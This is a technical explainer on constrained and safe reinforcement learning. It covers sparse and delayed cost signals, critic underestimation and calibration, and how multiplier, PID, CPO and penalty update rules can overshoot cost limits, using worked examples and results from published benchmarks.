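Some signals are late because of how people record them. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) studies training on a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each recording stops at the first unsafe step, if there is one, and gets a single label, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In the paper's simulated highway task, a step is unsafe when the agent's car comes within a distance of 0.2 of another vehicle. A label of 1 shows that the car got too close, but not whether the mistake was the last lane change or an acceleration long before it. The paper's method therefore spreads the cost over the earlier decisions.

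### How the critic comes to predict too little cost

One cause is a shortage of examples. If an action leads to an accident once in 1,000 tries and the agent has tried it 100 times, there is a 90% chance that it has never had an accident, so its estimated risk is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 1%, ten times the true risk. The estimate is correct on average but too low most of the time. A low training error doesn't rule out this problem, because a critic that never predicted an accident would be right on 99.9% of tries.

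The critic also learns from its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. It trains Q_c(s, a) towards the cost of the current step plus γ times its own prediction for the next state, instead of waiting for the end of the episode. If that prediction is too low, so is the target. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 that enters at every step can build up to 0.05 × 0.99/0.01, or about 5.

The errors lean towards low cost because the policy chooses among the predictions, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's prediction for each is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal probability, so the errors for each action average zero. At least one prediction will be 8 in three cases out of four, so if the agent always picks the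 action with the lower prediction, the predicted cost of its choice averages 9, while the true cost is still 10. With ten such actions, the average prediction for the chosen action is almost exactly 8.

Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, the method behind PPOPID. They compared each critic's predictions with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both critics underestimated the cost throughout training in several environments. This doesn't isolate the cause, because a new network's predictions typically start near zero, so they would be too low at first even without any selection by the policy.

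Whether low cost predictions do harm depends on how the algorithm uses them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which also deals with recorded data, points out that a reward critic can be wrong about amounts as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that predicts too low may lead to an unsafe policy. This applies to algorithms that compare the critic's prediction with a limit. A typical multiplier method instead compares measured costs with the limit and uses the critic only for differences between actions, so an error of the same size everywhere cancels out of Q_c − V_c. Predictions that are too low in some places but not in others still do harm, and an average can't reveal them.

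In the extreme case, the data contain no accidents. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward and a cost of 1. Since the learned cost model has no example of the unsafe event, it predicts a cost of 0 for both. Reward minus λ times predicted cost is then 1 for the unsafe action and 0 for the safe one, for any λ. The policy therefore keeps choosing the unsafe action, and λ grows forever because the real cost stays above the limit.

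### Checking predictions against outcomes

A critic is well calibrated if about 1% of the states it rates at 1% risk lead to an accident. To check this, the researcher freezes the policy, runs fresh episodes and picks one random state from each. For each state, the researcher records the critic's prediction and the cost that followed, discounted by the same factor the critic uses. The researcher then sorts the states into bins by predicted cost and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average outcome. States near the time limit need care, because the episode ends before their full cost has appeared.

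The table shows invented results from 10,000 episodes, ignoring discounting.

| Predicted risk of an accident | States | Accidents predicted | Accidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 8,000 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,500 | 6 | 15 |
| 1% to 10% | 400 | 16 | 20 |
| Above 10% | 100 | 50 | 24 |

The critic predicts about 74 accidents in total and 75 happen, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. But accidents are ten times as common as predicted in the states the critic rates safest, and only half as common as predicted in those it rates most dangerous. A policy that keeps its predicted accidents low will spend most of its time in the states rated safest.

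This check takes many episodes when accidents are rare. With 300 episodes, the lowest bin would hold about 240 states, with a 62% chance of seeing no accident in it. In a simulator, the researcher can start episodes from states saved shortly before past accidents, which produces many more accidents per episode. The comparison remains valid for those states because the critic predicts the cost that follows from a given state, however the agent got there.

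Recall, the share of real accidents that the critic flagged in advance, is easier to measure. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* identifies recall on the states the policy visits as the key to keeping the cost model's error small.

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) report something close to a calibration check for a simulated two-legged walker. They train a network to predict whether a whole episode is acceptable, then plot its predictions against each episode's true cost. Predictions are high below the cost limit, drop quickly above it and vary most near it. The plot shows that the network can tell acceptable episodes from unacceptable ones. Because it groups episodes by true cost rather than by prediction, it doesn't show whether 90% of the episodes with a prediction of 0.9 are acceptable.

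### Training the critic to expect the worst

If a critic tends to predict too little risk, one remedy is to push its predictions up. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this in 2020 with a signal that is 1 when the robot fails catastrophically and 0 otherwise. Their critic minimises

α(−E_π[Q_c(s, a)] + E_data[Q_c(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q_c(s, a) − target)²].

The last term is ordinary training towards the bootstrapped target. The other two raise the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would take and lower it for actions in the replay buffer. With a separate entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

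Q_c(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1),

where μ(a|s) is the action's share of the buffer in that state. With α = 0.1, an action that the policy takes 40% of the time but that makes up only 10% of the buffer gets an extra 0.3 of predicted risk. If the two shares are equal, the action gets nothing extra. The critic is therefore pessimistic about the policy's new habits, even before they have caused an accident. It offers no such protection against a rare accident in an old habit.

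The agent's threshold for rejecting an action is (1 − γ)(χ − V̂), where χ is the allowed failure rate and V̂ is the rate measured in the previous round of training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ to 0.03. With γ = 0.99 and no failures in the last round, the threshold is 0.0003. In rounds of 30 episodes, a single failure would raise V̂ to 0.033 and make the threshold negative, so no action could pass and the agent would take the least risky action it had sampled. A sparse signal can therefore make the filter alternate between normal operation and rejecting every action.

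The comparison used four seeds and included CPO and a safety critic built from an ensemble of separately trained networks. Both also came close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic did so much earlier in training.

An ensemble can also make the cost estimate pessimistic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and uses their mean prediction plus k standard deviations, which adds a margin only when their predictions differ. Where the data contain no accidents, the critics have all trained on zeros and will probably all predict zero, so the margin disappears.

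*COP-Q* (2026) reports a related failure. Its method uses how several critics' reward and safety estimates vary together. In experiments that replaced the safety signal with a binary indicator of whether the robot was still healthy, the critics' safety estimates became nearly identical. COP-Q lost its safety advantage over a simpler pair of independent critics, and training became unstable for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

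MICE, a method from Gao and colleagues, adds pessimism only near known danger. It stores unsafe states from recent experience and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It compresses the states and computes the similarity between two of them as ξ/(distance² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001. The similarity is 1 for identical states, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.03 and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so each stored state affects only its close surroundings. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities to the ten nearest stored states. Its weight shrinks over time, and also when the critic's predictions exceed the agent's actual costs.

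On eight simulated tasks with six seeds, MICE violated the constraint less during training than its competitors, with similar reward. On the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost never exceeded the cost limit. The critic's average error also moved close to zero. These experiments mostly used cost limits of 25, so they don't test accidents as rare as one in 1,000 episodes. MICE also can't store an accident until the agent has had one.

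### Planning ahead and repeating rare accidents

Another approach uses planning to avoid tracing a cost back through a long series of earlier actions. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trains several networks to predict the robot's next state and a classifier to label states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the robot simulates many action sequences, each eight steps long. It scores each sequence by the highest cost predicted with any of the networks, discards the unsafe sequences and refines its search around the rest. If no sequence looks safe, it continues the search from the lowest-cost ones.

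The classifier sees so few unsafe states that it could be right nearly all the time by labelling everything safe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe states in separate buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe states in the training data. They also use an ensemble of decision trees instead of a neural network, because they expect it to cope better with unbalanced data.

The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds. The second planner used the same models but subtracted a penalty for violations instead of discarding unsafe sequences.

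| Task | Discards unsafe sequences | Subtracts a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 |

Both planners had the same classifier and buffers, so the difference comes from the planning rule and isn't evidence that the resampling helps. Liu and colleagues also claim that their method is 40 times as sample-efficient as TRPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal 1, but their own figures, 10,000 steps against 4 million, give a factor of 400. Their planner was given object coordinates, which are easier to predict than Safety Gym's default distance readings. Planning eight steps ahead is enough to steer around a hazard on the floor, but not to foresee that a battery will be empty 500 steps later.

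Showing the classifier rare accidents more often distorts its probabilities. If 0.1% of states are unsafe but the training set contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, the odds of an accident in the training data are 999 times too high. The classifier then gives a state with a true risk of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, a predicted risk of 91%, or odds of about 10 to 1. Dividing the predicted odds by 999 corrects this. Resampling also adds no new information, and a flexible network that trains 100 times on each of ten accidents may memorise them.

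### Grading the signal

A designer who can measure how badly the agent violates a constraint, not just whether it does, can use a graded cost instead of a binary one. Tomilin and colleagues use both kinds in CRAX. The costs for speeding, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving the permitted area are binary. The cost for rising too high grows with the height above the threshold, and the cost of some hazard zones grows with how far the robot has entered.

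These graded costs distinguish a graze from a deep intrusion and help the agent learn which way leads out of the hazard. But they remain zero until a violation begins, so the signal is just as rare. To learn from episodes without violations, the agent needs a cost that rises before one occurs, such as one based on the distance to the nearest hazard.

Changing the cost also changes which policies meet the limit. The table compares three robots under a limit of 25. The distance cost rises from 0 at half a metre from a hazard to 1 at its edge, and stays at 1 inside the hazard.

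| Robot's behaviour | Binary cost | Depth in metres | Distance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 0.1 m outside hazards for 50 steps | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Drives 0.1 m inside hazards for 30 steps | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Drives 0.5 m inside hazards for 30 steps | 30 | 15 | 30 |

Only the first robot meets the limit under the binary cost, while all three meet it under the depth cost and none meets it under the distance cost. A designer who replaces the binary cost with a graded one therefore has to set a new limit, or keep the original cost for updating λ and reporting results.

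One form of grading leaves the total unchanged. Let Φ(s) measure how close the robot is to a hazard, and let s′ be the next state. The new cost is

c′ = c + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving towards a hazard now adds to the cost immediately, and moving away subtracts from it. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted added terms sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the policy can't influence its starting state. Adding Φ(s_0) back to the discounted total recovers the original discounted cost. The subtraction can make c′ negative, so this form doesn't suit algorithms that assume nonnegative costs.

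*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) corrects actions directly using a graded quantity, a control barrier function h(s) that is positive in safe states. The program adjusts any action that would make h fall below (1 − α) times its current value. If h is the distance to a wall and α = 0.1, a robot two metres away must still be at least 1.8 metres away after the next step. The program predicts that step with a learned model and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, because the average prediction can overstate safety. The paper reports returns similar to those of existing methods, with significantly fewer violations. But someone has to supply h, which requires knowing more than a yes/no signal provides.

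When nobody can write down a graded cost, an algorithm can estimate one from labels. Low and colleagues designed TraCeS for settings where a person or a monitor only accepts or rejects whole episodes, or parts of them up to a checkpoint. TraCeS estimates the probability that an episode is still acceptable by multiplying one factor between 0 and 1 for each step. If a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.49, its factor is 0.5 and its cost is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A factor of 1 means no cost. PPO-Lagrangian then trains on these estimated costs, which tend to peak near the step where the true cumulative cost crosses the limit.

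TraCeS kept its mean cost below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks in the paper's main table, although it never received the true cost or the limit. A simpler estimator using the same kind of labels exceeded 25 on five tasks and reached 284 on one. TraCeS needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task, which a simulator can supply more easily than a person. In a small study with a human labeller, it also outperformed two other estimators with only 100 labels per seed.

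The method handles late labels better than rare ones, because it has to learn what rejected episodes have in common. If one episode in 1,000 contained an accident, 5,000 labels would include only about five rejections.

### Does the cure make the agent timid?

All these remedies risk penalising safe behaviour, so they may produce overcautious policies. A pessimistic critic can also keep the agent from taking the route that would correct the critic's estimates, as happened to WCSAC in the guarded maze. *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges that its safety margin narrows the agent's choice of policies.

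*Safety Modulation* (2025) penalizes large predictions from its critic to keep it from overestimating future risk. If accidents are rare, this penalty could pull the predictions further towards zero. Researchers should therefore measure whether the critic overestimates or underestimates risk before they correct it.

To answer the charge of overcaution, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost in MICE with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so they conclude that MICE does more than make the agent cautious. The comparison is weak, though, because a constant added to every step raises all cost predictions by about the same amount and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Placing the same extra cost around randomly chosen states would be a fairer test.

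TraCeS does have a safety margin built into its training constraint. Low and colleagues require at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, but the constraint they train on limits the average estimated cost per episode to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Suppose the estimator gives acceptable episodes a cost of 0 and unacceptable ones a cost of 7, the most it can assign to a single step. The average then stays within the limit only if at least 98.5% of episodes are acceptable.

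Caution doesn't explain all the reward that TraCeS lost. On three of the running tasks, it earned 13% to 21% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost, but its costs were also higher, whereas an overcautious policy would have had lower costs. The estimated signal probably guided the policy less accurately than the true cost would have.

A remedy may also enforce a different constraint from the one the designer chose. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in its own method. At each step with a cost c, the method multiplies that step's reward and all later rewards by e^(−kc), where k sets the severity, as if the episode might end there. A violation therefore reduces the expected reward immediately, but the method constrains the probability of surviving, not the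 total cost.

With k = 1, a policy that has a cost of 10 in a tenth of its episodes and zero in the rest survives about 90% of the time. Raising that cost to 1,000 leaves survival at about 90% but raises the mean cost from 1 to 100. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival can stay fixed while total cost grows without limit. They consider survival better for local limits, such as the load on a joint, and total cost better for budgets, such as fuel. Someone who wants to prevent even a first accident may prefer to measure survival, but a high survival rate doesn't guarantee that the average cost is within a limit.

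### Tests for a poor signal

The log should record how many batches contain no cost. If most contain none, and λ drifts down for long periods between sudden jumps, costs are too sparse for the batch size. If λ climbs steadily while behaviour and cost stay the same, the critic may be failing to detect the event, as in the example with two actions. A map of visited positions helps to rule out poor exploration. An agent that passes a hazard in nearly every episode but still hits it occasionally has already explored that area.

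Each test changes one part of the signal and measures the original cost afterwards.

| Change | Likely cause if violations fall |
|---|---|
| Start some episodes shortly before past accidents | Too few accidents in the data |
| Charge the cost at the action that caused it, or raise γ | Delay |
| Correct the critic with measured costs from repeated simulations | Errors in the critic's predictions |
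| Train on a graded cost | Any of the three |

The graded cost is a sensible first test because it covers all three causes, which the other tests can then separate. Much larger batches can be used instead of starting near accidents, but the result is less informative because larger batches also make each policy update less noisy.

Repeated simulation takes many runs when accidents are rare. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes about 1,200 simulations of each action from the same state. That is too many for every state in a training run, but feasible for a few dozen states near a hazard. If the critic ranks the actions in those states in the same order as the simulations do, but the policy still moves towards the riskier ones, the problem is probably in the policy update rule or the multiplier.

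## When the update rule breaks the constraint

An agent can explore well and get a clear cost signal but still finish training above its cost limit. The update rule, which turns estimates of reward and cost into a change to the policy after each batch of experience, can go wrong even when those estimates are right.

A minimal example has one decision per episode. The agent either takes a shortcut, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or waits, which has neither. Its policy is the probability p of taking the shortcut, so its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. With a cost limit of 0.1, the best policy is p = 0.1. There is no hidden detour this time, and the algorithm is given the exact value of p, so neither exploration nor the cost critic can cause a failure.

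### How a multiplier overshoots

A multiplier method maximises p − λ(p − 0.1). The slope of this expression in p is 1 − λ, so with both step sizes at 0.1 the updates are

p ← p + 0.1(1 − λ)
λ ← λ + 0.1(p − 0.1),

with p kept between 0 and 1 and λ kept at or above 0. Both lines use the old values of p and λ, as in the rule that Belouadah and colleagues give for multiplier methods. At p = 0.1 and λ = 1, neither number changes. The table shows what happens when the agent starts close to this solution.

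| Update | p | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.099 | 1.054 |
| 32 | 0.041 | 0.997 |
| 47 | 0.098 | 0.937 |
| 63 | 0.168 | 1.000 |

The multiplier λ always lags behind p. It rises as long as p is above 0.1, so it peaks just as p gets back to the limit. The high λ then pushes p far below the limit. When λ has fallen back to 1, p is at its lowest, and λ keeps falling until p returns to the limit. Because λ is now low, p rises above the limit again.

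p and λ circle the solution when plotted against each other. Each update turns them by arctan(0.1), or 0.0997 radians, so a full circle takes 63 updates. Each update also multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + 0.1²), an increase of about 0.5%, because a straight step along the edge of a circle ends slightly outside it. The swing therefore grows by about 37% per circle. In the third circle p reaches 0 and can't fall any further. From then on it swings between 0 and about 0.22 without settling.

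Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. With both step sizes at 0.01, a circle takes 628 updates, and the swing grows by 3% with each circle. If the program updates λ with the new value of p instead of the old one, the swing keeps its size. Diminishing returns can make it shrink. In this example, an entropy bonus with a coefficient above about 0.009 is enough to shrink the swing, which may be another way the bonus helped PPO-Lagrangian on Reacher Reach.

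The overshoot is much larger if λ starts at 0. From p = 0.1, the agent is taking the shortcut every time by update 11, while λ is still only 0.52. By update 34, λ has risen to 1.96 and p has fallen to 0. The agent then waits in every episode for about 97 updates, because λ has to fall below 1 before the shortcut is worthwhile again. With a limit this strict, λ falls much more slowly than it rises, because cost can't be negative. An agent with zero cost is only 0.1 below its limit, so λ drops by 0.01 per update, whereas it rose by 0.09 per update when the cost was 1.

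Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that λ can't fall at all when the limit is zero. If λ starts too low, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time, and if it ever gets too high, the agent stays overcautious. When Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value of λ in PPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 25, large values often produced overcautious policies, and small ones could lead to long violations or swings in cost.

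Real training adds to the delay. Belouadah and colleagues updated each policy for up to ten rounds on a batch of 20,000 steps before changing λ once. They used a multiplier step size of 0.01 for FOCOPS and CUP, compared with 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS took longer than PPO-Lagrangian to recover from a violation on six of nine tasks, and CUP took longer on seven. A slower multiplier would explain this, although both methods also update the policy differently from PPO-Lagrangian.

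### A safe average and an unsafe last policy

Although p never settles, its average over a full circle is almost exactly 0.1. This follows from the multiplier's update, which adds up all the excess cost so far. After T updates with step size α, starting from λ₀,

λ_T ≥ λ₀ + α Σ (J_c(π_t) − d),

with an inequality because the floor at zero can only raise λ. Rearranging gives

average excess cost ≤ (λ_T − λ₀) / (αT).

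If λ has risen from 0 to 1 after 1,000 updates with α = 0.1, the policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.01 on average. As long as λ stays bounded, this average excess shrinks towards zero or below with more updates, even if individual policies land far above or below the limit.

Nothing similar holds for the last policy. In the example, p is above the limit for nearly half of every circle, so a researcher who stops training at an arbitrary moment has an almost even chance of keeping an unsafe policy. At the worst moment, the policy's cost is more than twice the limit.

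The average policy is easy to build but awkward to use. The researcher saves the policy after every update and picks one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode. Averaging the networks' weights would not work, because the resulting network's cost can be quite different from the average cost of the saved policies. Like any coin-tossing policy, the random mixture also leaves some episodes unsafe.

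Choosing one saved policy with a low cost and a good reward is usually simpler for deployment, but the chosen policy needs to be tested again on new episodes. If a researcher measures 50 saved policies with a few noisy episodes each and keeps the best one, its result probably reflects luck as well as quality.

### Reacting to the present excess

An ordinary multiplier depends only on accumulated excess. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed setting it with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines three terms:

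λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe),

where e is the present excess J_c − d, Σe is the excess accumulated so far and Δe is the latest change in e. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier.

The proportional term, K_P e, removes most of the delay. In the shortcut example, K_P = 1 raises λ by an extra 0.05 as soon as p reaches 0.15, and the extra disappears when p returns to 0.1. The swing then shrinks by about 4.6% per update, so only about 4% of it is left after one circle. With K_P below 0.1, the swing still grows. The derivative term raises λ while cost is rising, even before cost crosses the limit, but it also reacts to random jumps in cost from batch to batch.

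The evidence that this works is fairly good but mixed. In CRAX, PPOPID exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian did during training. CPPOPID, the PID method that Belouadah and colleagues tested, recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged runner has to stay under a speed limit, recovery took 9 epochs instead of 26. But CPPOPID also had more violations on seven of the nine tasks, possibly because a policy that makes small swings around the limit crosses it often. Faster correction evidently doesn't guarantee a useful policy either, since CPPOPID had much lower returns on all four navigation tasks, including 6.4 on Point Goal compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

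A fixed gain can also correct too much or too little, because the same change in the network's weights can affect cost strongly at one point in training and hardly at all at another. Let g be the excess cost and ∇g its gradient with respect to the weights. A proportional term with gain K changes the excess by about −ηK‖∇g‖²g per update, where η is the policy's step size. With η = 0.1, K = 1 and ‖∇g‖² = 100, the change is −10g, so a cost that was 1 above the limit ends up 9 below it. With ‖∇g‖² = 0.01, the excess shrinks by only 0.1% per update.

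CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, divides by the squared slope. Its effective multiplier is

λ_eff = λ + α max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. By itself, the extra term now removes the same fraction of the excess, ηα, on steep and flat ground. It comes from working out the smallest change in the weights that would bring a linear forecast of the cost back to the limit. It vanishes whenever the policy is within the limit, so the correct solution stays where it was.

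In the shortcut example the slope of cost is 1, so the extra term acts like a proportional controller that works only above the limit. Each circle shrinks the swing to about a third of its previous size with α = 0.85, and to about 85% with α = 0.3. Belouadah and colleagues used these two values, 0.85 for tasks with a speed limit and 0.3 for navigation.

CSPO was compared with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, ten million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. Its final cost was below 25 on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods within the limit. Some of its leads were small, as on the four-legged Ant task, where its return was 3,232 ± 85, compared with 3,134 ± 92 for PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS also met the limit and had a higher return than CSPO (2,871 compared with 2,008).

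CSPO recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, typically in 3 to 5 epochs. But APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier without dividing by the slope, was nearly as fast on most tasks and faster on three, including HalfCheetah, where it needed 3 epochs and CSPO needed 8. So most of the gain over PPO-Lagrangian seems to come from responding to violations immediately, and less from dividing by the slope. APPO differs from CSPO in other ways too, so running CSPO with the divisor fixed at 1 would be a cleaner comparison.

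Belouadah and colleagues also grouped CSPO's violations by the slope of the cost. On the humanoid task, CSPO took 6.2 epochs to recover where the slope was steep and 2.3 where it was flat. They see the slower recovery as deliberate caution near steep boundaries, where the agent kept about 99% of its reward. They acknowledge that the method needs accurate estimates of the cost's slope, and that these estimates become noisy when costs are sparse.

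### CPO's linear forecast

Constrained Policy Optimization has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. At each update it solves a new problem for the change Δ in the network's weights:

maximise g_r·Δ  subject to  J_c − d + g_c·Δ ≤ 0  and  ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g_r and g_c are the slopes of reward and cost at the current policy. The matrix H translates a change in weights into a change in action probabilities, and δ is the size of the trust region, the area around the current policy where CPO relies on its forecasts. If no step inside the trust region brings the forecast cost down to the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the forecast cost as much as possible.

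The first constraint is a straight-line forecast of a cost that follows a curve. Suppose the shortcut policy depends on a weight θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 0.07, the cost is 0.03 below the limit. The slope of p is 0.065, so the forecast allows θ to rise by 0.46. That step fits inside a trust region of δ = 0.01, the value in Belouadah and colleagues' CPO runs, but it raises the true cost to 0.107, about 7% above the limit.

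Noise in the measured cost can do much more damage. With 30 episodes per batch and a true cost at the limit of 0.1, the measured cost has a standard error of 0.055, more than half the limit. If the true cost is 0.2, one batch in eight has a measured cost of 0.1 or less, and CPO then treats a policy at twice the limit as feasible. CPO checks each step before accepting it, but the check uses the same batch, so it has the same errors.

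A multiplier method also uses noisy cost measurements, but it accumulates them in the multiplier λ. If the cost stays above the limit for many updates, λ keeps rising until the policy changes. CPO recomputes its penalty from scratch at each update, so a forecast that regularly underestimates cost leads to the same mistake every time.

CPO did badly when Ray and colleagues tested it in the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments. The table shows their averages, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. Violation is the excess cost at the end of training, and the cost rate covers all of training.

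| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than those previously used to test it. The multiplier methods enforced the limit fairly reliably despite their own approximation errors. Ray and colleagues note that these results contradict the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym study.

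They didn't test their explanation by changing the batch size or the trust region. The comparison also used only three seeds and hand-tuned settings, and it left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version of CPO had used to detect them earlier. CPO's average violation depends heavily on one robot, Doggo. The violation was 0.353 with the point robot, 0.361 with the car and 1.065 with Doggo. Without Doggo, the average would have been 0.357, which is still many times the figure for either multiplier method.

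A later implementation of CPO, tested by Belouadah and colleagues, came much closer to the limit, which was also 25. It finished with costs of 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3 on the four navigation tasks. These tasks aren't identical to those in Safety Gym, but the costs differ enough to suggest that CPO's failure in Safety Gym came partly from settings or code, not just from the idea behind the method.

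### CPO at a zero limit, and SB-TRPO

With a cost limit of zero, CPO tends to fail in the opposite way. It can't find a step that brings the cost down to exactly zero, so it spends much of its time on recovery steps, which ignore reward.

Wagner and colleagues use a two-step example to show how this can trap the agent permanently. Suppose a robot can earn its reward only by entering a room, and one of the two actions inside the room is unsafe. The best policy enters every time and then takes the safe action. But a robot that starts with random actions sometimes takes the unsafe one, so entering more often would raise its cost, and no recovery step will make it do so. If the robot enters half the time at the start, it can never earn more than half the attainable reward, even after it has learned to behave safely inside.

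At each update, SB-TRPO finds the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction β of it, which leaves some of the step for improving reward. The rule is the same as CPO's at a zero limit when β = 1. With β below 1, the robot in the example can use part of each step to make the unsafe action less likely, without having to stay out of the room.

In practice, the algorithm computes one step that is best for reward, Δ_r, and one that is best for reducing cost, Δ_c, and mixes them:

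Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c.

The rule uses the smallest share μ of Δ_c that achieves the required cost reduction. Suppose Δ_r would raise the cost by 1 and Δ_c would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so μ = (1 + 1.5)/(1 + 2), or 83%. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version of the rule converges to the lowest attainable cost, and to the best reward among the policies with that cost. The proof doesn't cover neural networks trained on noisy estimates.

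The experiments compared SB-TRPO (β = 0.75) with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million steps per run. The other methods all had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the share of episodes with no cost, then the average reward.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% / 7.5 | 99% / 0.96 | 81% / 13 |
| Point Push | 79% / 0.43 | 77% / −1.6 | 78% / −0.65 |
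| Car Push | 71% / 0.53 | 93% / −1.4 | 89% / −0.21 |
| Point Goal | 68% / 2.4 | 86% / −1.5 | 79% / 0.11 |
| Car Goal | 66% / 2.1 | 82% / −0.89 | 75% / 0.29 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% / 860 | 100% / 880 | 60% / 160 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% / 49 | 99% / −3.8 | 33% / 21 |

CPO was safe more often than SB-TRPO on three of the four push and goal tasks, but its reward was negative on all four, while SB-TRPO's was always positive. On Point Goal, however, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still contained a violation, and its average cost was 18. Wagner and colleagues think that sparse costs and noisy estimates partly explain the remaining cost, and they recommend additional safeguards when such a policy is in use.

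An update should improve reward if it is at an angle of less than 90° to the direction that increases reward fastest. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60° to 70° to this direction, while CPO's were around 90° or above, as expected of an algorithm that is usually in recovery.

When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the older methods' rewards on the harder tasks rose modestly, but safety clearly got worse. On the velocity and circle tasks, the methods used the extra allowance without gaining much more reward.

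### Penalties, switches and budgets

Other families of methods avoid both the drifting multiplier and the constrained step. Tomilin and colleagues tested several of them on eight CRAX tasks at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. In the table, a method wins a setting if it has the highest reward among the methods with a cost below 25.

| Method | Settings with a cost below 25 | Wins |
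|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 |

The method that most often stayed within the limit rarely earned the most reward. The percentages count PPOPID's four near misses at Level 2 as failures.

P3O, the penalty method, maximises J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d). The penalty coefficient κ must be at least as large as the correct multiplier, which is 1 in the shortcut example. With κ = 0.8, taking the shortcut every time scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, while staying at the limit scores 0.1, so the agent exceeds the limit.

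A large κ can instead make p oscillate. With κ = 20, the value Belouadah and colleagues used for P3O, the slope is +1 below the limit and −19 above it. If the step size is 0.01, p climbs from 0 to 0.11 in 11 updates, crossing the limit, then drops back to 0 on the next. Its average is 0.055, so the agent earns about half the attainable reward. Smoother penalties avoid this sudden drop, but the agent settles above the limit. With a penalty of (κ/2)(p − 0.1)², it stops where p exceeds the limit by 1/κ, so κ = 20 gives a cost of 0.15.

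P3O's penalty coefficient starts small in CRAX, so the agent has to violate the constraint for a while before the penalty is large enough to stop it. This is consistent with P3O's fast learning and large violations during training.

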